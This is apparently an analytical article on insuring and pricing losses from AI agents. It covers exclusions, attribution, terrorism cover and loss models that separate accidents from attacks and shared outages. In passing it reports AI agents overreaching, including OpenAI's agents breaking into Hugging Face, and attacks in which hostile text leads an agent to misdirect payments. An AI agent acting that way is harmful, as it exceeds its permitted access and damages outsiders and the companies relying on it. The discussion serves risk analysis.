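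An insurer therefore has to decide whose intention counts as the company's. Cyber policies commonly count only the intentions of senior executives, so they might cover sabotage by the lead engineer but not by the chief executive. Employee-crime insurance covers some thefts by staff.

These rules are awkward to apply to overreach by an AI agent. An insurer of Hugging Face would probably have seen the intrusion by OpenAI's agents as a break-in like any other. An insurer of OpenAI might have asked whether the staff who reduced the models' safeguards expected harm to outsiders, a much harder question to answer.

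Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack because they blamed Russia for it. The company had $1.75 billion of property insurance that covered all risks except those listed, and one exception was hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not extend to a cyberattack that arrived through civilian accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. The insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, and neither side disclosed the terms.

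By then, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members to write clearer exclusions. From March 31, 2023, their standalone cyber policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. NotPetya disrupted banks, airports and government offices in Ukraine, so it might well meet that test. Merck might still be able to claim today, because some model clauses restore cover for computers outside the impaired country.

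These exclusions depend on attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. Governments often have better evidence than insurers, but they may keep quiet to protect their sources or avoid a diplomatic row. Under some model clauses for the Lloyd's market, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are blames another state. If that government takes too long or declines to say who was responsible, the insurer has to prove it some other way.

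In AI incidents, the first public attribution may come from a company. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the Claude Code attack, but an insurer might need more than the developer's word to refuse a claim. Early suspicions can also be wrong about the kind of culprit. When Hugging Face went to the police, it did not know that the intrusion came from another company's test.

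Exclusions also distort the record people use to estimate attack rates. Suppose an insurer pays ten large cyber claims a year, and a new clause excludes the kind of attack behind three of them. If the same attacks happen the next year, the insurer will pay seven claims, and anyone who uses paid claims to count attacks will conclude that attacks fell by 30%.

### Insuring AI in 2026

In 2026, most insurance against AI losses was unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI but may still cover its risks. A claim under such a policy would depend on general wording about negligence, property damage or computer systems. Property insurers were in a similar position before the NotPetya cyberattack, and most of the insured losses from it fell under policies that did not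 mention cyberattacks.

Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The exclusions define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code, which would include both a program that drafts birthday greetings and an agent that pays refunds.

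W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI by any person. If shareholders sued the shop's directors over money lost to doctored photos of kettles, Berkley could argue that the exclusion applied because the fraudsters had used AI, even if the shop had not.

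Both exclusions can remove accidents and attacks alike because they depend on the technology involved, whereas the Lloyd's exclusion depends on who was behind an attack. If AI claims fall after 2026, an estimator will need to know which kind of wording the insurers adopted.

Companies can also buy affirmative cover, which explicitly covers certain AI losses. Firms in this market include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and its competitors Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to a post by one of the company's employees published by the Institute for Law & AI. Trout and colleagues think the biggest deployments will need 10 to 100 times the $50 million limit of the largest policies they describe.

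That would be plenty for the refund company, but the policy may exclude the shared loss the company most needs covered. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the model. No single customer can prevent such a failure, and an insurer could face claims from all of them at once. But the exclusion is hard to apply. If the agent pays for a kettle that never existed, the model may have invented the order, or the shop may have connected the agent to the wrong database. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell which happened.

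The shop could try to recover its loss from the provider instead, but the provider may not have enough insurance either. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 filing to go public that its insurance might not cover all the harm an AI incident could cause, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to do so, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

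Another clause determines how many events a loss counts as. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The shop could face the same dispute if fraudsters used one piece of crafted wording 200 times and took $1,000 each time. With a $10,000 deductible per event, the insurer would pay $190,000 if the frauds counted as one event and nothing if they counted as 200. If the policy instead had a low limit per event, the shop would want the frauds counted separately. An accident raises the same question when one software bug causes 200 wrong payments, but a fraudster who knew about the deductible could also choose the size of each theft with it in mind.

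The CSIS study *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that AI is moving much faster. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures on how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would help with ordinary errors, but much less with a rare attack on a model provider, because there may be no incidents to record.

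### The government's share of terrorism losses

Insurers have withdrawn from a shared risk before. The September 11 attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and many then excluded terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in many kinds of business policy, though businesses can decline it, and commits the government to share the largest losses.

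Loss sharing begins only after the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, in consultation with the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must cause damage in the United States (with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions). One or more individuals must have committed it to coerce the American public or influence the government. The Treasury secretary can't certify an act that causes less than $5 million in property and casualty losses.

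The government shares insurers' losses from certified attacks if those losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of policy, and the government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all, and the government would pay $400 million. Neither the government nor insurers pay for combined losses above $100 billion a year.

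When the insurance industry's own payments are small enough, Treasury must add a surcharge to commercial policies to recover 140% of what it spent, which could be $560 million in this example. Businesses that declined terrorism cover pay the surcharge too.

Treasury allows the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program to cover cyberattacks under eligible policies, but certifying a cyberattack as an act of terrorism could be difficult. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a Government Accountability Office statement to Congress, gives three reasons. Stealing data may not count as violent or dangerous, many attackers want money rather than political influence, and the damaged computers may be abroad.

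Neither bad update would likely have qualified. Nobody attacked CrowdStrike's customers, and the hackers behind NotPetya were trying to hurt Ukraine, not to coerce Americans. An AI agent that disabled a power grid while pursuing its assigned goal would probably not qualify either, because no individual would have meant to coerce anyone. A company could therefore suffer the same outage from four different causes and share the loss with the government only when the cause was an attack meant to coerce Americans.

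The program expires on December 31, 2027. A House bill, which a committee approved 51 to 2 in January 2026, would extend the program to the end of 2034 and change the certification process. A Senate bill introduced in April would only extend the program to the same date. Both bills were still pending when the U.S. Treasury reported in June. A one-year policy that starts after January 1, 2027 will outlast the program, and an insurers' trade group warned that its members would begin excluding terrorism from such policies.

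Most of the businesses and insurers that wrote to Treasury want a long extension, and Naamane expects insurers to limit coverage or leave some markets if the program isn't extended. The disagreement is over cyber losses that don't count as terrorism. A broader program would protect companies against losses from an attack like NotPetya, but it could encourage them to rely on the government and spend less on security. Naamane suggests making federal help conditional on security requirements. In 2022 her office asked two agencies to assess whether a federal insurance program is needed for catastrophic cyberattacks, and three years later they had not finished.

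### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Each year, Treasury also uses the program to describe a hypothetical attack in detail and ask insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The insurers' estimates total about $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion from the cyberattack. The government would pay about $4.8 billion of the total and later recover it through surcharges.

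*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar annual exercise for catastrophic AI risks. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had set out the theory in *Dark Speculation* (2025), written with Carson Ezell (who had no part in the bioterrorism dispute) and other colleagues. That paper describes the "Lucretius problem," the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Its proposed remedy is to have some people invent and refine disaster scenarios while others estimate the damage.

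The proposal has several merits. War games about AI already exist, but they rarely end with an actuary estimating the losses. Insurers know which policies they have sold and can work out which would pay out. Describing a disaster in enough detail to estimate its cost may also reveal a cheap way to prevent it. Carpenter and colleagues report that the terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and note that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable.

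They accept that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of a plane crash in Virginia. But they argue that the damage would often take familiar forms. An insurer can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing whether a terrorist, a faulty update or an AI agent caused it. The same reasoning makes the CrowdStrike accident useful, and it has the same weakness. The Ashburn scenario assumes that engineers restore the cloud within a week, but an attacker who wanted lasting damage would try to prevent that.

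Carpenter and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the discipline of underwriting would lead insurers to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Treasury asks insurers to estimate the loss if an event happens, which they can do without considering how likely it is. A $14.6 billion loss with a 1 in 100 chance each year has an expected cost of $146 million a year. At 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $1.46 million. Insurers would report the same loss in either case, so their answers are estimates of severity rather than prices. The terrorism models that insurers use do include frequencies, however.

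Treasury has tried using a commercial model to add probabilities to cyber scenarios. For a ransomware worm that infects most users of a vulnerable operating system, the model estimates that 61 insurers together face a 1% chance each year of losing at least $3.3 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing at least $49 billion, almost 12 times their annual cyber premiums. These results look more precise than the evidence allows, because the record of ransomware attacks is far too short to show what happens once in a thousand years. Treasury also left policy exclusions out of the calculation. If a foreign state released the worm, insurers might owe much less than the model suggests, and their customers would bear the rest.

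A scenario also can't reveal disasters that nobody thought to describe, or harm to uninsured people. But an AI version could be more informative if it covered the same event with several different causes. Suppose a major model provider goes down for a week. Insurers could estimate what they would owe if the cause was a faulty update, a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI agent that overreached. The disruption is the same in each case, so any difference between the estimates must come from the policy terms. Insurers could then repeat the estimates for an attacker who destroys the backups and keeps the provider down for a month.

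## Building a loss model that separates the causes

Scenarios like these give an insurer the size of a shared loss. To set a price, it has to combine them with the accidents and separate attacks that its customers suffer in an ordinary year. The calculation is easiest to check if it keeps the causes apart until the end:

accidental loss = use × failure rate × average loss

deliberate loss = attempts × success rate × average loss

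shared loss = chance of the event × total loss if it happens

The insurer repeats the last line for each scenario, using a low and a high estimate of the chance instead of a single number. It needs a separate version of the second line for insiders, because they succeed far more often than outsiders. For overreach, it needs the formula based on how often agents get stuck. The examples below leave both out to keep the arithmetic short.

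Researchers have built similar cyber insurance models. One by Zeller and Scherer, of the Technical University of Munich, sorts incidents by whether somebody caused them on purpose and whether they hit one firm or many. A tailored attack on one company, a clerk's mistake, widespread ransomware and a cloud outage each belong to a different class. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) estimates the number and size of losses for each category of risk, then adds the links between companies.

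People who build models of this kind commonly assume that the number of claims is unrelated to their size. That is reasonable for clerks' mistakes, but attackers who discover a profitable method may use it more often and on richer victims. If the number of attacks and the average loss both double, the total loss quadruples.

### Where the numbers come from

No single organization has all the data. The ratings in the last column are rough.

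| Term | Useful data | Who has them | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Requests handled, amount of text processed | Customer, model provider | Small |
| Failure rate | Error logs, tests on ordinary tasks | Customer, outside testers | Moderate, since some errors go unnoticed |
| Loss per accident | Claims, costs of similar human mistakes | Insurers | Moderate |
| Attempts | Blocked and failed attacks, including those on similar companies | Customer, model provider, security firms | Very large |
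| Success rate | Attacks staged by competent testers | Testers, model developers | Large, and the figures age quickly |
| Loss per attack | Permissions, payment limits, past claims | Customer, insurers | Moderate if there is a hard limit, otherwise large |
| Chance of a shared event | Outage histories, a few past disasters, expert judgment | Providers, risk modelers | Very large |
| Total shared loss | Which customers rely on which provider, policy terms | Insurers, providers | Large |

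Insurers usually estimate how much a company uses AI from its size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly, with the model provider's help, much as some car insurers record how customers drive. They report that AI use typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to full production, a change that wouldn't show up in its revenue. They also note that public incident databases rarely give exact costs. An insurer can estimate some of these costs from older claims, because a chatbot that gives bad financial advice creates much the same liability as an employee who does.

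The attempt rate is much harder to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) splits it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year. The paper models nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help, discussed their answers and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the probability of success, partly because quantities like these, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

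The success rate has to use the same definition of an attempt as the attempt rate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that an attacker whose first 100 tries fail will apply what he learned to the 101st. A model that treats the tries as independent will therefore underestimate his chance of eventually getting in. It is safer to count one attacker's whole effort as a single attempt, and to have testers put in a similar effort.

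Mixing the two definitions can cause a large error. Suppose five attackers a year each send a company 100 messages, and testers succeed in 1% of their own 100-message attacks. The company should expect 0.05 successful attacks a year. If the insurer instead multiplies all 500 messages by 1%, it will expect five.

Modelers often rely mainly on expert judgment for shared events. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* draws on a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts about widespread malware and cloud outages, for which some of the data modelers need are scarce or don't exist. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and concluded that the clearest new obstacle to insurance is many companies' dependence on a few underlying models.

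The correlations between cloud providers' failures are also uncertain. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) uses assumed values because there have been too few outages to estimate them. Such assumptions hardly affect the average loss but can greatly change the chance of an extreme one. Suppose two providers each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure would cost an insurer $20 million. The expected loss is $800,000 a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the chance of losing $40 million in one year is 0.04%. If the providers always fail together, it is 2%, or 50 times as high.

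### A hundred policyholders

In a hypothetical portfolio, an insurer covers 100 companies that use AI agents. Each company has two accidents a year, at $5,000 each. Each also averages 0.05 successful attacks a year aimed at it alone (for example, five attempts with a 1% success rate), at $400,000 each. A single attack on the model they all use would cost the insurer $40 million, and experts put the chance of one at 0.5% to 5% a year.

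| Cause | Yearly cost per policyholder | Yearly cost for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Individual attacks | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Shared attack | $2,000–20,000 | $0.2–2 million |
| Total | $32,000–50,000 | $3.2–5 million |

An underwriter who has cost data only for accidents might apply the $5,000 figure to all 2.05 incidents a year. That would give $10,250 per policyholder, between a fifth and a third of the right amount. Even in a year without a shared attack, the insurer would collect about $1 million and expect to pay out $3 million. Attacks cause two-thirds of the losses in an ordinary year, but they are easy to overlook because they make up only about 2% of incidents.

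An underwriter with complete claims records would do better. They could calculate that accidents and individual attacks together cost $3 million a year, or $30,000 per policyholder, without knowing what caused each loss. That figure will stay accurate until accidents and attacks start to change at different rates.

This price leaves out the shared attack, and claims records aren't enough to determine how much to add for it. Ten years without such an attack would happen about 95% of the time if the yearly chance were 0.5%, and 60% of the time if it were 5%. The insurer therefore has to choose a price within an $18,000 range that depends entirely on that yearly chance, which is poorly known.

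Even if the insurer charges $50,000 each, the top of the range, it isn't safe. It collects $5 million a year and pays out $3 million in ordinary claims, so it would need 20 years to save enough for the shared attack. It therefore has to hold other capital or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

Selling more policies wouldn't solve this problem. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the variation in losses that remains however many policies an insurer sells. If the shared attack has a 5% chance of happening and costs $400,000 per policyholder, the average yearly loss per policyholder still has a standard deviation of about $87,000. This is true for 100 companies or 100,000, as long as they all rely on the same model.

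### Two attacks recorded as accidents

The portfolio has five individual attacks in a typical year. Suppose the claims staff record two of them as accidents, perhaps because the agent seemed to have paid the wrong person by mistake.

| | Correct records | Miscoded records |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 200, costing $1 million | 202, costing $1.8 million |
| Individual attacks | 5, costing $2 million | 3, costing $1.2 million |
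| Total | $3 million | $3 million |
| Forecast if attacks double | $5 million | $4.2 million |
| Forecast if accidents double | $4 million | $4.8 million |

The past total is correct in both columns, so an auditor comparing it with the insurer's payments would find nothing wrong. The error appears when one cause changes. If attacks double, the miscoded model underestimates losses by $800,000 because it holds two of the original five attacks constant. If ordinary use doubles and accidents double with it, the model overestimates losses by $800,000.

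Miscoding can also waste money on the wrong safeguards. A program that halves accidents appears to save $900,000 a year, but really saves $500,000.

Similarly, an insurer that overlooks a shared cause can underestimate how many incidents a very bad year could bring. In *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, Zeller and Scherer (2024) modelled a hypothetical portfolio of ten companies with an average of 55 incidents a year, most of them from events that hit several companies at once. They calculated the annual number of incidents that the insurer should expect to exceed no more than once in 200 years. It was 113 with correct records, 90 if the insurer linked each incident to its shared event only half the time, and 76 if it treated every incident as separate. Because the average was 55 in all three cases, each company's price would look right until a very bad year.

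Zeller and Scherer trace the problem to how insurers divide the work. Legal experts usually settle claims, and they need to know whether the policy covers a loss. The description of what went wrong may be in a phone call or a scanned report and never reach the database that actuaries use.

Some shared causes are also much easier to spot than others. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail servers and hit an estimated 60,000 victims. The attacks were so widely reported that insurers could link the claims fairly easily. Flaws in Windows' printing service later that year were harder to link to claims, because an attacker could use them to get into a network and do the damage much later on a different system. If an AI agent read a hostile document in March and misdirected payments in June, the loss would be just as hard to trace back to the document.

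### When nobody knows the cause

Now suppose the claims staff are more careful and record the two doubtful losses as "unknown." The actuary still needs a forecast. Write *q* for the probability that each loss was an attack. If attacks double next year, then

forecast = $4.2 million + *q* × $0.8 million

With *q* at 0 this matches the miscoded forecast, and with *q* at 1 it matches the correct one.

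The actuary should estimate *q* from other large losses, because the unexplained losses cost $400,000 each and the known accidents cost $5,000 on average. If investigators found that 8 of the last 10 losses above $100,000 were attacks, 80% is a much better starting point. Dividing unknown cases in the same proportions as known ones, a common shortcut, would be a bad mistake here. It would set *q* at about 1.5%, because only 3 of the 203 incidents with a known cause were attacks, and give a forecast of $4.21 million.

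Even that comparison may mislead, because unsolved cases are not typical. A competent attacker may have deleted the logs, but a careless company may never have kept any, and careless companies have accidents too. The actuary should therefore try a range of probabilities. If *q* is between 50% and 95%, the forecast is between $4.6 million and about $5 million, and the insurer should report both figures.

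If one gang may have been behind both losses, then either both were attacks or neither was. With *q* at 50%, the average forecast is still $4.6 million, but the correct forecast is either $4.2 million or $5 million. An actuary who treats the losses as unrelated will underestimate the chance of either extreme.

The insurer can use the range to decide whether to investigate further. If it would charge the same price and hold the same reserve at both ends, it can leave the cases open. If the higher forecast would require another $400,000 of capital, paying someone to examine the logs may be cheap by comparison.

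### What current proposals can supply

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing AI cover. In simplified form, it is

premium = severity × probability × use × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and shared losses. Claims records should eventually supply the probability. Until then, Trout and colleagues would estimate it with performance evaluations, which test how often a system fails at its ordinary tasks. They would use red teaming, in which testers attack the system, to find the upper end of severity.

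Unlike old claims, tests are available now and measure the customer's own system in its current version. Two companies can build very different agents on the same model, and an industry average would hide the difference. Evaluation scores are therefore a sensible input when pricing accident risk.

The formula lacks an attempt rate for attacks. Suppose performance tests correctly predict two accidents a year for each company in the portfolio, and a red team shows that an attacker could take $400,000. Multiplying the two accidents by a loss of $5,000 each gives $10,000 a year, which omits attacks, while using $400,000 instead gives $800,000, which counts every accident as an attack. The correct figure for accidents and individual attacks is $30,000, but the insurer can't calculate it without knowing how often people attack.

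A red-team test estimates how often an attack succeeds once somebody has decided to try. It doesn't show how many criminals will try, because the testers are paid to. If each successful attack costs a policyholder $400,000, the same 1% success rate means an average annual loss of $20,000 with five attempts a year and $200,000 with 50.

A red team can't establish a strict upper limit on severity either. If it finds a way to take $400,000, the worst possible loss is at least that much, and a better team might find a way to take more. A payment limit that the agent can't override does cap the loss.

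The missing term also affects discounts. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and they want similar incentives for AI. Suppose better safeguards halve the success rate in the portfolio to 0.5%. At five attempts a year, that saves $10,000 per policyholder, or 20% to 31% of the full price, so a 25% discount would be about right. But if attempts rise to 20 a year, the annual cost of individual attacks rises to $40,000 per policyholder despite the better safeguards. The policy itself could contribute to such a rise because insurance against crime can encourage criminals, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge.

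Xu and colleagues focus on severity. They would price each job using the agent's trace (its record of actions, such as reading a file or deleting a database), the customer's assets and the policy terms. Written rules score each action on features such as whether anyone can undo it and how much it could affect. The customer's assets matter because a deletion that costs nothing in a test environment might cost a bank a great deal.

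In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. A flat price had overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000. Experts checked 300 of the method's loss labels and accepted 295. In 1,000 real coding traces, using the scores to decide when to stop or review the agent reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

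These results are encouraging for sorting customers by how much they could lose, but they are weaker evidence that the prices would match real claims, because the portfolio was simulated and the losses came from the researchers' own rules. Xu and colleagues say that claims histories for AI agents don't yet exist. Traces also may not reveal an attack, since a refund to a fraudster may leave the same record as a refund to an honest customer. The mathematical result behind the method assumes that jobs are independent draws from one distribution, which poorly describes an attacker looking for jobs that score as safe.

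Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes that insurers assess what each agent has authority to do, map which customers depend on which suppliers, and test scenarios for shared losses. Zhu argues that cyber insurance developed this way before insurers had long claims records, and cautions that developers' test results are not loss experience. Zhu also treats autonomy as a leading factor in the price because it affects both the frequency and the size of claims. That is sound, but an agent's authority affects accidents and attacks differently. Raising the refund agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 makes mistakes more expensive, and it may also attract fraudsters who had ignored the shop.

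Zhu also wants policies to state in advance how to divide a loss with several causes, and a forecasting model needs a rule for such losses too. If an engineer leaves a gap by mistake and a fraudster uses it, the loss should count once, as an attack, because it would not have happened without an attempt. The engineer's mistake belongs in the estimate of how often attempts succeed.

The SaferAI work comes closest to filling the gap because it has separate terms for the number of attackers and their attempts. Touzet and colleagues also insist that test scores, which measure what a model can do, are an input to a risk estimate and not the estimate itself. But Murray and colleagues studied criminals who use AI against other people's computers, so an insurer can borrow their method for attacks on AI agents but not their numbers. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at all.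 When they had language models stand in for experts, the models' estimates of probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, so an insurer can't rely on a chatbot for an attempt rate.

The last proposal, *AI Catastrophe Risk* by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides AI losses into six "event families" for CyberCube's insurance clients. The list is useful for finding scenarios that an insurer has overlooked, but it gives no frequencies and only partly separates the causes. "Adversarial exploitation" has its own family, but that family includes both hostile instructions to an AI agent and a deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million. The families for physical harm and for failures in the AI supply chain each include accidents and deliberate acts. The paper puts the Hugging Face break-in under "automated decision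 failure."

Laux and colleagues justify putting malicious and accidental acts in the same family by arguing that AI blurs the line between them and that a breach is just as real either way. That holds for an insurer deciding whether a policy covers an existing claim. But to forecast next year's claims, the insurer should split the mixed families by cause, because an outage and a poisoned model have different chances of happening and may last for very different lengths of time.

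### Checking the model

Insurers usually check a loss model with a back-test. They fit the model to earlier years, forecast a later year they left out, and compare the forecast with what happened. They should do this separately for each cause.

Suppose attacks on the portfolio double from five to ten, raising the total number of incidents from 205 to 210. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 14 a year, so nobody watching it would notice the change, even though losses have risen from $3 million to $5 million. The change is much easier to see in the count of attacks. If attacks were independent and still averaged five a year, ten or more would occur in only about 3% of years. Real attacks cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but ten attacks would still be a good reason to investigate.

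Counting failed attempts helps show which part of the forecast was wrong. The model predicts about 500 attempts on the 100 companies. If the ten successful attacks came from 1,000 attempts, then attempts have become more common, but if they came from 500, the safeguards have become easier to beat. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers how often they block a customer's requests. These counts would help, but someone would have to check a sample of the blocked requests because filters also block legitimate ones.

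After one bad year, the insurer should revise its old estimate rather than discard it. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which combine an initial judgment with new evidence according to how much weight each deserves. If the insurer considers its initial estimate of five attacks a year as informative as one year of data, a year with ten attacks raises the estimate to 7.5. If it considers the initial estimate as informative as four years of data, the estimate rises to 6. The insurer should choose the weight before it sees the new data, or it will be tempted to pick the weight that gives the answer it prefers.

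An insurer can't confirm the chance of a shared attack by back-testing. By the rule of three, it would take 60 years without one to rule out a yearly chance of 5%. But the insurer can use small outages to test other parts of the scenario. When a model provider goes down for two hours, the insurer can compare the customers who had trouble with the list of those it thought depended on that provider. The $40 million estimate assumes that all 100 companies depend on the same model. If only 60 of them report problems, the estimate may be too high, although some of the others may not have needed their agents during those two hours.

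Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests frequently, for example every quarter. A fixed schedule isn't enough, because the refund company could raise its agent's payment limit the day after a test. The policy should also require customers to report such changes when they make them. A new model requires new estimates of the failure rate and the success rate. Wider permissions require a new estimate of the loss per attack, and probably of the attempt rate. Switching providers may leave the customer's own losses unchanged but move the customer into a different shared scenario.

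Several signs suggest that the model is failing:

- The average accident becomes more expensive for no obvious reason. In the miscoded portfolio it cost about $8,900 instead of $5,000, because the accidents included two attacks.

- Customers that use the same model report similar losses within a few weeks, and the records treat them as unrelated.

- Successful attacks increase while recorded attempts fall. Attackers may be practicing elsewhere, or the detection system may have stopped working.

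- Red-team results improve from one quarter to the next, but attack claims don't fall. The testers may be using methods that criminals have abandoned.

- The share of losses with an unknown cause grows, especially among the largest ones.

- The estimated range for a shared attack gets narrower although nobody has found new evidence. The people who use the number may simply have become used to it.
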